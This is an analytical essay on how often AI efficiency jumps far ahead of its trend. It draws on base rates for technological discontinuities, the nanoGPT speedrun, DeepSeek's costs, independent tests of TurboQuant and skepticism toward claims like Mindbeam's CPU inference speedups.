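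Even a confirmed result would be weak evidence about GPUs. Much of Frostbite's energy saving comes from handling fewer instructions. Excluding the clock signal, instruction handling used 27% of the comparison core's energy and 6% of Frostbite's. GPUs already save much of that energy by applying one instruction to many numbers. Frostbite would also still need to fetch a large model's weights from external memory.

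The agents looked where most chip designers do not. Earlier engineers had built dataflow machines, in which a program's structure also determined what could run in parallel, but Yazdanbakhsh recounts that these never sold widely because ordinary chips kept getting faster and were better suited to existing software. Frostbite would need new software too. But people had also found this neglected idea. Tendrils Compute, a start-up in Cambridge, England, is developing a similar chip and the programming language that Frostbite uses.

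Architect Labs has also applied its method to neural networks. Peddie reports in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that the company's Redwood Nano design already runs transformers on a reconfigurable chip, and that an AI system wrote the circuit description and supporting software in under two weeks. Peddie calls the project "a prototype and a projection". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company wants to design chips with AI developers and other customers, so it has a commercial reason to present the method favorably.

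Cheaper chip design may matter more to outsiders than any of these chips. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends with AI agents, designed a small neural network chip and submitted it for manufacture within five weeks. The chip shares a production run with other people's designs, which keeps the price down. Five weeks is far less than the two to three years Hooker gives for a commercial chip. However, a chip that could compete with an H200 would still need an advanced factory, fast memory and software that other people are willing to use.

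## How often does a technology jump far ahead of its trend?

If one person with AI agents can design a chip in five weeks, more outsiders will be able to test their ideas. It is harder to estimate how often such ideas lead to a large gain, and the main evidence is the history of other technologies. Researchers who have counted abrupt jumps estimate that a given technology has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a very large one. However, they measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. This measure works poorly for AI because the price of a given level of performance already falls several-fold each year.

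### Counting jumps in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) was an attempt to find out whether AI might advance abruptly. For each new record in a technology, the research group worked out how long the earlier trend would have taken to reach it. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the invention came 95 years early.

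The group called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as ship size, explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events caused all of these jumps. On average, a trend had 0.001 such jumps a year.

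The size of a jump can depend greatly on how the researcher extends the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ships had been growing exponentially, it came about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's ships had been growing along an even steeper curve, and by that trend it was only 11 to 13 years early.

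The size of a jump depends just as much on the choice of measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. This was a jump of about 2,000 years for a short message, but a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar.

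The 32% figure is an upper bound for technologies in general because the group went looking for jumps, starting with inventions that people thought had been abrupt and offering bounties for more examples. The yearly rate, however, may understate how often modern industries produce jumps, because it averages over all the trends, including some that cover thousands of years in which little changed.

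AlexNet, the best-known outside advance in neural networks, did not count as a jump of even ten years ahead of its trend. It beat the runner-up by a wide margin, but error rates in the competition had already been falling over the previous two years, which is a short trend to judge by. No chess program between 1984 and 2018 counted as a ten-year jump either.

### A sample of ordinary technologies

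The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. The list includes aviation, radar, candles, condoms and roller coasters. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had probably seen a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, or 24% of the 50 technologies.

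Sempere assumed that a third of the big jumps would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, leaving 4 technologies out of 50, or roughly 10%. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three of them. His assumption is therefore reasonable, though eight cases is a very small sample.

To get a yearly rate, he counted the years until each technology's first big jump, starting from 1750 or from when the technology began, whichever was later. Excluding printing, which jumped before 1750, the average wait was 88 years, which implies a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that jumps at all. Multiplying this by the 10% gives 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random.

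AI Impacts' rate is also 0.1% a year, but the match is partly a coincidence. Its sample favored technologies that advanced abruptly, which raised the rate, but it also included many centuries of slow progress, which lowered it. When Sempere counted each technology's full history, his rate for technologies that jump fell from 1% a year to 0.1%.

For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large, robust jump at some point to 30%, partly because he thought OpenAI's GPT-3 might have been one. He put the chance at about 2% a year if such a jump occurs, which comes to 0.6% a year overall. He said his adjustment was not principled and that more thought might change the figure substantially. Other forecasters replied that OpenAI had spent more on a larger model and got roughly the improvement that a known scaling law predicted. The 0.6% is best treated as one person's intuition, unlike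 the 0.1%, which has at least some historical data behind it.

The essayist Gwern Branwen objected that, with enough hindsight and enough archives, someone can make almost anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution. He thought it more useful to ask whether a change was abrupt for the people it affected. European ships may have improved steadily for centuries, but their arrival was still abrupt for the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had not left out jumps like this. He had counted radar as one even though engineers improved it in several steps during the Second World War, and German submarines became much less effective once it was in use. If he had missed some jumps, his count of 12 would be too low.

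Gwern's objection applies most to people who do not follow the relevant figures. Specialists already knew about quantization in early 2023, but Willison had expected to wait years before he could run a GPT-3-class model at home. A forecaster who tracks prices is less likely to be surprised, because a change that is gradual in the price data will not invalidate a forecast based on that data.

### How many years is a tenfold gain worth?

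If a measure improves by a factor of $r$ each year, a sudden gain by a factor of $G$ is worth

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln G}{\ln r}$$

of progress. The hard part is choosing $r$. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the price of a given level of performance was falling. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price anyone charged for those tokens. They then compared models of similar ability released between April 2024 and November 2025, keeping only those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of science and mathematics. Data on software engineering were sparser but pointed to a similar rate.

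Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and from competition among sellers. Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of competition by looking only at models that anyone can download and run, whose sellers have little room for high profits. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left about a threefold improvement a year from better algorithms, training data and model design. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes attributes most of this to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An outside method that made the small model run faster would multiply those savings.

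The table converts gains into years using the trend that best matches each kind of gain. The chip rate is an Epoch AI figure that Byrnes cites, and the memory rate follows from the 17-fold growth in ten years that Ma and Patterson report.

| Kind of gain | Matching trend | Yearly factor | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain | Factor needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower price for equally good answers | Price of a given benchmark score | 5 | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 9.8 million |
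| Better algorithms for running models | Algorithmic part of the price trend | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 59,000 |
| Cheaper arithmetic on a new chip | Operations per dollar | 1.3 | 8.8 years | 17.6 years | 14 |
| Faster answers for one user | Memory bandwidth | 1.33 | 8.1 years | 16.3 years | 17 |

A chip that did ten times as much work per dollar would be almost nine years ahead of the trend for chips, but the price of an answer would reach a given level only 1.4 years sooner. The smaller number is more useful for predicting what AI will cost, because software and competition drive most of the fall in price.

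Taalas's HC1 chip is much further ahead of trend in speed than in cost. By the company's figures, it is 8.6 times as fast for one user as Cerebras, an improvement that would take over seven years at the growth rate of memory bandwidth. Its estimated cost per token is lower than on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips by a factor of less than three, a drop that would take at most eight months at the trend in prices. The chip also can't benefit from newer models. It appeared 19 months after the model it runs, and at a threefold improvement a year, algorithms would have become 5.7 times as efficient in that time.

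The jumps AI Impacts found look much smaller against a trend of fivefold improvement a year. The last column shows how many years that trend would take to produce the same multiple.

| Event | Gain over the previous best | Size of the jump in its own trend | Size at five times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, height | 4.8 times | over 1,000 years | 1.0 year |
| *Great Eastern*, weight | about 5 times | about 400 years | 1.0 year |
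| First non-stop transatlantic flight, speed | about 4 times | 351 years | 0.9 years |
| Nuclear weapons, energy per weight | over 2,000 times | about 7,000 years | 4.8 years |

When a technology already improves fivefold a year, even a gain as large as the one from nuclear weapons would be less than a ten-year jump. A hundred-year jump would require a gain by a factor with 70 digits, which no computer could deliver. The base rate of 0.1% a year therefore can't be the chance of a tenfold or hundredfold gain in running AI. Such a gain equals far fewer years of progress than the jumps that AI Impacts and Sempere counted, so it could well be more common, but neither of them measured how common.

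The price trend itself is uncertain. On the science test, prices fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring group of models but 1.7-fold for the worst-scoring group. A tenfold gain equals eight months of price decline at the faster rate and over four years at the slower one. More recent data don't show whether the fast decline has continued or slowed. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tracked the price of a completed task from April 2025 to July 2026 and could not determine whether it had risen or fallen. Its data covered only 14 of the 87 most cost-effective models, and most of its figures for earlier months used token counts from July or August 2026.

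Estimates for training vary even more, and they apply only to methods that reduce training compute, such as SLIDE. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, finds estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety organization MIRI, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold. At Ho's 2-fold to 50-fold a year, a tenfold cut in training compute would equal between seven months and just over three years of progress.

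### Many small steps

People who expect steady progress argue that a language model has so many parts to improve that no single discovery matters much. One of their main examples is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model of about 124 million weights to a fixed accuracy in the shortest time. All contestants use eight H100 chips and the same text. By early 2025, they had cut the time from 45 minutes to 3 by combining 21 changes to nearly every part of the program. If the changes had been equally useful, each would have made training about 14% faster.

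METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 training-speed records by March 2026, when the record time was 1.43 minutes. It used an AI assistant to help sort the records by originality. Fairly routine changes made training 21 times as fast, and deeper ideas sped it up by only another factor of 1.5. One contestant gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released attention library.

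The contest supports the view that small steps can add up to a large gain, but the gain was not steady. The record time stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. After early 2025, each new record cut the time by little more than 1% on average. Much of the early progress came from catching up with existing methods. By METR's count, ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries account for a 6.7-fold gain, adapted ideas for a threefold gain, and ideas invented in the contest for a 1.6-fold gain.

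The rules also exclude some changes that might produce a jump, since contestants can't use a larger model or different text. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach finds no record whose benefit clearly grows with model size, and some of the tricks probably won't work on larger models. He estimates that efficiency for models of this kind improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026. The contest also measures training, so it offers only indirect evidence about the cost of running a model.

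A less restricted comparison also shows gains accumulating. Andrej Karpathy, whose code was the starting point for the contest, calculated that matching GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026 (Willison, 2026). That is a 600-fold fall, or about 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes roughly divides it into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the code and 8-fold from better text. He calls this a plausible guess and says he is not an expert, but it shows how costs can fall very far without any single large jump.

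### Rare large ideas

The opposing view is that researchers search unevenly, so a simple and powerful idea may go unnoticed for years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers a version of this argument for human-level AI, in which intelligence depends mainly on one simple algorithm and finding it could bring enormous progress at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. The same reply is a reason to doubt a huge jump in running efficiency, but it doesn't rule out a hundredfold gain, which would equal only about three years of the price trend.

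Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain in training that they could explain to the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, and they concluded that progress came more in jumps than smooth trends suggest. Yet charts of language models' perplexity show no obvious jump when the transformer arrived in 2017.

Both can be true because the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, which rose about fourfold a year for notable models. Developers therefore benefited from one idea gradually, over many years. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. A smooth curve can hide how much of the progress depends on a single discovery, and it may flatten if computation stops growing.

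A switch to a new approach can also look gradual, because new approaches usually start out worse than the old ones. People improve them and switch once they are slightly better, so performance rises smoothly even though the design has changed completely. GPUs followed roughly this path. In 2005 they had little or no advantage over well-tuned CPU code for training, and they improved for seven more years before AlexNet.

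There is some evidence that simple ideas go unnoticed in heavily studied areas. OpenAI's mistaken rule for balancing model size against training text went uncorrected for two years. Byrnes suggests that the mistake mattered little until models became very large, and that finding it required expensive experiments. In the nanoGPT contest, an AI agent discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a problem that human contestants had missed for months. But both errors were found fairly soon, and neither correction brought close to a hundredfold gain.

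Large improvements have become less frequent in older areas of computer science. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) traced families of algorithms, with each family solving one standard problem. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families then known, and the share was lower in later decades. Some algorithms may have reached their theoretical limit, or researchers may have found the easy improvements first. Methods for running large language models are much newer, so they may have more easy improvements left.

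The widely adopted improvements to running models have so far been modest by this standard. llama.cpp's 4-bit format and speculative decoding can each make a model nearly three times as fast, which equals about eight months of the price trend at five times a year. Tuning is also limited, as Byrnes points out, because a chip can't use more than 100% of its capacity. In Chen's test on the H100, that limit allowed at most a 3.3-fold gain. A hundredfold gain for a single user would need a different way of storing or using the weights, and a history of small software improvements provides little evidence about how often people find one.

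## Why are such breakthroughs hard to see coming?

It is hard to tell from history how often hundredfold gains arrive, so forecasters would like to spot particular ones in advance. This is difficult because nobody can fully describe an idea before having it, some developers keep their work secret, researchers overlook much of what others publish, and a rival technology can improve for years before it is good enough to use. Investors can also react suddenly to methods that have been public for months, as they recently did with DeepSeek's R1 and Google's TurboQuant.

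### Predicting an idea without having it

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no scientific method can predict the future growth of knowledge. Anyone who could state today exactly what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age forecaster who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe one, and in doing so he invents it himself.

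People can predict some things about a breakthrough without having the idea behind it. An engineer who saw software repeatedly writing attention scores to memory and reading them back could have predicted that someone would find a way to avoid this, even though describing FlashAttention in detail before 2022 would have required inventing it. Similarly, an engineer can tell from the H200's idle arithmetic units that much faster answers are possible, but not how to get them. A forecaster can also estimate how often large gains arrive, as AI Impacts and Sempere tried to do, without knowing what the next one will be.

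Prediction is harder when experts believe that a gain is impossible. Grace describes how physicists thought the standard theory of superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and a year later they found a related one that did so above 90 kelvin. Extrapolating from earlier records would not have predicted this jump, but the first ceramic gave a year's warning. Grace also found that sharp changes in a trend's growth rate usually came with a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the first result from a new approach deserves more attention than its size suggests.

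### Work kept secret

In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now called RSA. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT found the method independently and published it in 1977, four years after Cocks.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep such breakthroughs secret. Taalas still does not disclose its multiplying circuit, and patent applications usually become public only 18 months after filing. Trading firms profit from predictions that are slightly faster or better than their rivals', so they have little reason to publish a cheaper way of running networks. Some may already have one, but outsiders cannot tell, so it is impossible to say how much secrecy matters.

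Secrecy is less of a problem when public technology improves quickly. If the price of a given level of performance falls fivefold a year, it falls elevenfold in 18 months. A firm that hid a tenfold saving for that long would have no advantage left, unless its method could be combined with everyone else's improvements. A firm that uses its secret to sell cheaper tokens also reveals through its prices that it has found something.

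### Published and ignored

Researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it goes almost unnoticed for years and then becomes widely cited. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues looked for such papers among 22 million publications in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015). They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the actual count fell below the line:

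$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$, $\ell_t$ is the height of the line and $t_m$ is the best year. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. One that gets no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10 scores 90.

There was no gap in the scores between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, so delayed recognition is a matter of degree. Many of the highest-scoring papers became important in a different field from the one they were written for. One was Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize data. The paper received most of its citations about a century after it was published.

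The score is little help in forecasting because calculating it requires knowing a paper's best year. Before such a paper attracts attention, it looks like the far larger number of papers that never do.

Methods for running language models can also go unused even after people have read about them. The Kaitchup's *TurboQuant* (2026) estimates that well over 100 published methods for compressing the KV cache offer better trade-offs than the simple ones in most inference software. At the time, the main version of vLLM supported only 8-bit storage for the cache. Some of this neglect is probably justified, since a method that looks good in its own paper may lose its advantage in a working server.

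### Improvement below a threshold

A new kind of vehicle can't set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until it can make the whole trip. Until 1957, planes were the fastest way to deliver a weapon over that distance. That August, the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. By Grace's rough estimate, it cut the travel time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

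Rockets had been faster than planes for over a decade. Germany's V-2 of 1944 reached about 3,500 miles an hour, but it flew only about 200 miles, so it had no effect on the transatlantic record.

A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so its range depends on its speed. If air resistance and the Earth's curvature are ignored, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed $v$ travels a distance $R = v^2/g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Its average speed over the ground is

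$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

A ballistic missile has to average about 8,000 miles an hour to make the shortest Atlantic crossing, which is about 1,600 miles. If missiles reached that range before planes reached that speed, the record for the fastest crossing had to jump.

Grace argues that someone watching two trends could have forecast this. Rockets were gaining speed faster than planes, and the formula gives the speed a rocket needs to cross. Reaching eight times the V-2's range required only $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times its speed. The forecaster would not have needed to know how engineers would reach that speed.

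Planes had overtaken ships in a similar way. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed for an ocean liner six years later, but only for hundreds of feet. By the time planes could cross the Atlantic in 1919, their speed had been improving for 16 years.

For a new kind of AI chip, the threshold might be the size of model it can hold or the accuracy of its arithmetic. Suppose a chip runs models 20 times as fast as a GPU but holds only a billion weights, and its capacity doubles every year. If customers want at least 30 billion weights, the chip will have no effect on the market for five years and then bring a 20-fold gain in speed almost at once. Anyone following its capacity would have years of warning. But the threshold can also rise, and if the models customers want double in size every year too, the chip will never catch up.

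### Did DeepSeek's technology jump?

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that used machine learning to trade shares. Liang Wenfeng, one of the fund's founders, set up the laboratory in 2023, and it could use thousands of NVIDIA chips that High-Flyer had bought. DeepSeek's origin was unusual, but its employees worked on deep learning and published their methods in detail.

Two of DeepSeek's methods make its models cheaper to run. The first stores one compressed list of 576 numbers for each token in each layer, from which the model can recover the keys and values for all its attention heads. At 16 bits per number, DeepSeek's R1 needs about 70 kilobytes of cache per token. Llama 3 8B needs almost twice as much, although R1 has over 80 times as many weights. The second method is a mixture of experts with many small experts. DeepSeek also saved money in training by doing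 most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and by exchanging data between chips while they calculated.

The disputed cost figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it used to build R1. The company counted 2.788 million hours on NVIDIA's H800, an export version of the H100, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which comes to $5.6 million. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion weights in use for each, require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The number of hours is plausible because it implies that each chip ran at about a third of its full 16-bit rate.

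The $5.6 million total covers only the final training run, and DeepSeek said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's servers cost about $1.6 billion, but DeepSeek could use them for many models, so that figure is not the cost of training one. Comparing the $5.6 million with another laboratory's entire budget would greatly exaggerate the gain.

DeepSeek published its attention method in May 2024 and the V3 report, which included the cost figure, in late December. It released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, NVIDIA's shares fell 17% in one day, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion. By then, investors had been able to read about the attention method for eight months and the cost figure for a month.

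Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a US competitor, replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was roughly on the existing cost trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability fell about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so on that trend an equally capable model would cost a third to a quarter as much. Amodei judged V3 to be weaker, which he thought accounted for another factor of two, so a cost about an eighth of Sonnet's would have been normal.

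Amodei had a stake in this conclusion, because he was defending his company's position and arguing for restrictions on chip exports to China. But Gundlach and colleagues measured a faster fall in prices than his fourfold rate, so he does not seem to have chosen an unusually steep trend. He also acknowledged that DeepSeek's work on the KV cache and mixtures of experts was innovative.

The best evidence for a jump is R1's price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, its best-known reasoning model. If prices fall fivefold per year, a 27-fold difference is about two years of progress, but o1 had been available in preview for only four months. Much of the difference was probably profit margin, since OpenAI had faced little competition. On 31 January, OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini at $4.40. Although the price fell abruptly, the methods that made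 R1 cheap to run had developed in public over the previous year.

### What did TurboQuant save?

TurboQuant had been public for even longer when it moved share prices. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025) published the method in *TurboQuant* in April 2025. Google did not promote it until 24 March 2026, when Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) announced in the company blog post *TurboQuant* that it could shrink the KV cache at least sixfold.

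Unlike llama.cpp's formats, TurboQuant does not need a scale for every small block of numbers. It works as follows:

1. It records the length of each key or value vector and scales the vector to length 1.
2. It rotates the vector in a random direction. This spreads any unusually large number across all the others, so that each one follows a known bell-shaped distribution.
3. It replaces each number with the nearest level from a fixed list that suits this distribution. For a 128-number vector at 2 bits, the levels are about ±0.04 and ±0.13.
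4. To read the vector, it looks up the levels, reverses the rotation and restores the length.

A second version uses one bit per number for a rough record of the remaining error, so that attention scores are correct on average.

The paper's results show how much this added to earlier work. KIVI is a method from 2024, and the scores are Llama 3.1 8B's averages on LongBench, a set of tests with long texts.

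| Method | Bits per number in the cache | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 16 | 50.06 |
| KIVI | 5 | 50.16 |
| KIVI | 3 | 48.50 |
| TurboQuant | 3.5 | 50.06 |
| TurboQuant | 2.5 | 49.44 |

TurboQuant matched the uncompressed model at 3.5 bits, a 4.6-fold saving. KIVI, an earlier method, had already done so at 5 bits, so TurboQuant improved on it 1.4-fold. The improvement may be smaller still, because *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that implementers left the first two and last two layers uncompressed to match the published results. In a 32-layer model, this would raise the average from 3.5 bits to 5.1.

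In its post, Google also mentioned a speed-up of up to eight times. That figure covers only the calculation of attention scores, and it compares 4-bit keys with 32-bit ones, which are exactly eight times as large. Servers normally store keys in 16 bits or fewer, which would reduce the ratio to four at most.

The effect on a whole server is even smaller. For an H200 serving Llama 3 8B to 128 users, each with a 4,000-token text, a 3.5-bit cache would cut the data read per step from 84.7 GB to 31 GB, making each step at most 2.7 times faster. Compared with an 8-bit cache, the speedup would be at most 1.6 times.

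In practice, TurboQuant often made servers slower. In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques tested four versions in vLLM on models with 30 billion to over 200 billion weights. Plain 8-bit storage doubled the cache's capacity with negligible loss of accuracy and no loss of throughput. In the two models they timed, TurboQuant reduced throughput to between 66% and 80% of the uncompressed level because the chip had to convert the numbers back to 16 bits before using them. The 3-bit version lost up to 20 points on difficult math and coding tests, which earlier tests on smaller models had not revealed.

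TurboQuant did help when memory ran out. During a burst of requests to a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the slowest users waited about 17 seconds for a first token without compression, under 3.5 seconds with TurboQuant, and only 1.3 seconds with 8-bit storage. AMD reports better results for TurboQuant in long conversations where cache space is the bottleneck, using code optimized for its own GPUs. The claim is narrower than Google's, and AMD has a commercial interest in it, but it suggests that some of the slowdown came from immature software.

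Much of the idea was also older than the 2025 paper. In *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work*, Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues (2026) show that TurboQuant's basic version is a special case of EDEN, a 2022 method for compressing messages between computers that train a model together. EDEN rotates vectors and uses the same levels, but it also adjusts the final scale, which reduces the error by 0.1% to 2.3% for vectors of 128 numbers. The group includes EDEN's inventors, so they have a stake in who gets credit. But their mathematical comparison is easy to check, and *OScaR* (2026) supports one of their criticisms, finding that the extra error-correcting bit makes models perform worse.

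The day after Google's post, Samsung's shares fell 4.8% and those of SK Hynix, another maker of memory chips, fell 5.9%. According to Quartz, the flash-storage maker Kioxia lost almost 6%. Seagate, which makes hard disks, also fell. A GPU doesn't normally keep its KV cache in flash or on hard disks, which suggests that investors reacted to a general story about memory. Digital Today reports that many saw the fall as profit-taking, since Samsung's shares had tripled in a year and those of SK Hynix had more than quadrupled.

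The change in March 2026 was therefore in how much attention the paper received. It was 11 months old, its main idea was almost four years old, and operators already had an 8-bit alternative that worked better in most cases. A forecaster who treated the fall in share prices as evidence of a sixfold gain would have been badly wrong.

### How much should a convincing demonstration count?

Large claims are common, and most do not survive comparison with a good existing system. As an illustration, suppose that 1 in 100 claims of a tenfold gain is real, and that a demonstration convinces observers for 90% of the real claims and 10% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims:

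| | Claims | Convincing demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 10 | 9 |
| False | 990 | 99 |

Only 9 of the 108 convincing demonstrations are real, so the chance that a convincing one is genuine is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 8\%$$

The demonstration has made the claim eight times as likely to be true, but it is still probably false. These numbers are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on the first, the share of claims that are real. If that share were 1 in 20, the claim would have a 32% chance of being true after the same demonstration.

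In June 2026, the start-up Mindbeam released Litespark-Inference, a program that runs models with ternary weights on ordinary processors. *Mindbeam touts dramatic performance improvements in CPU-based AI inference* (Gillin, 2026) reported a gain of 17 to 96 times over standard PyTorch, the most common software for neural networks. The company's own paper, *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (Dade, Morri and colleagues, 2026), gives 18 to 97 times.

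**A strong baseline.** The new program ran at almost the same speed on all three types of processor, but PyTorch did not.

| Processor | PyTorch, tokens a second | Litespark, tokens a second | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 Max | 2.20 | 39.92 | 18 |
| Intel Ice Lake / AMD Zen 4 | 0.43 | 41.20 | 96 |
| Intel Core Ultra 9 | 0.41 | 39.96 | 97 |

The largest gains therefore come from comparisons with the slowest baselines. PyTorch treated the ternary weights as ordinary numbers and used about 4.9 GB of memory on the Apple machine. Reading that much 2.2 times a second means reading about 11 GB a second, about a sixth of the rate Gerganov's first version of llama.cpp achieved on a MacBook in 2023. Dade and colleagues list Microsoft's software for ternary models but give no speeds for it. In 2025, Microsoft had reported 34 tokens a second (29 milliseconds per token) for the same model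 on a laptop. The machines differ, but by those figures Litespark is about 1.2 times as fast as Microsoft's software.

Dade and colleagues generated hundreds of samples with both their program and a more precise version of the same model, and they report that the text was identical. This is reasonable evidence that the program runs the model correctly, but it doesn't show that the model is as good as one with ordinary weights. Their memory figures are also inconsistent. They say they store each weight in 8 bits, which would take 2 GB for 2 billion weights, but they report a total of about 0.8 GB.

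The researchers tested only one model, with 2 billion weights, rather than a large, current one. They said that no other ternary model of significant size was publicly available. TurboQuant lost accuracy on harder tests and larger models, which shows why a small test is not enough.

Headline figures often describe a single feature rather than the cost of the whole system, and single features jump more often than overall measures do. Grace counted an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products and 0.7 for everything else, including jumps in unclear trends. On the Apple machine, Litespark used 0.79 joules of processor energy per token. An H200 using 700 watts to serve Llama 3 8B to 128 users could in theory use about 0.1 joules per token, for a model four times the size. A laptop owner may still prefer a local model, but Litespark is not a cheaper way to supply tokens in bulk.

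Mindbeam published its code, so anyone with a suitable computer can independently time it against Microsoft's. Independent tests of TurboQuant corrected the original impression within months, and also showed that replication needs care. *Read What Matters* (2026) points out that testers have to state which version of TurboQuant they used and count all the extra data it stores.

In the illustration, suppose that each additional check also passes 90% of real claims and 10% of false ones. Passing one raises the chance that the claim is real from 8% to 45%, and passing a second raises it to 88%. This assumes that a false claim that passes one check is no more likely than other false claims to pass the next. Repeating Mindbeam's comparison with PyTorch on more laptops would violate this assumption, because every run would use the same weak baseline.

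## What would a hundredfold gain change, and how can a forecast allow for it?

The effect of a verified hundredfold gain depends on how quickly operators can put it to use. New software can reach most existing chips within weeks, while a new chip must first be designed, manufactured and sold. Most published forecasts don't allow for either kind of gain. Adding a small yearly chance of one hardly moves a forecast's median date, but it can make an early date several times as likely.

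### From one machine to all of them

If a fraction $s$ of the installed base (all the AI chips already in use) runs $G$ times as fast as the rest, total output is multiplied by

$$1 - s + sG$$

If 1% of the chips in use are 100 times as fast as the rest, total output is 1.99 times what it would be if they were all the older kind. If 10% are, it is 10.9 times as high. Software that made every existing chip 100 times as fast would deliver the whole hundredfold gain at once.

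Even a doubling is less dramatic than it sounds, because the installed base is growing so quickly. Shafiq and Biewer (2026), in *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown 4.1-fold a year. If the whole base grows at that rate, it doubles every six months anyway. Fast growth also helps a new design spread. About three-quarters of the base would be less than a year old, so a chip that took over all production could do most of the world's AI work within a year.

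New chips take a long time to design and manufacture. Shafiq and Biewer put the full design cycle at about 18 months, and radically new designs may also need new manufacturing methods. Cerebras could build its wafer-sized chip only after its manufacturer, TSMC, developed a special process for it. Packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, has been a persistent bottleneck. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, expects AI to cut the design cycle to weeks, but that would not ease a packaging shortage.

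A software method is also delayed if it needs new weights, as ternary weights and tree layers do, because operators have to wait for the next large training run. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, added this delay to its model, which lowered the probability it gave to very fast progress.

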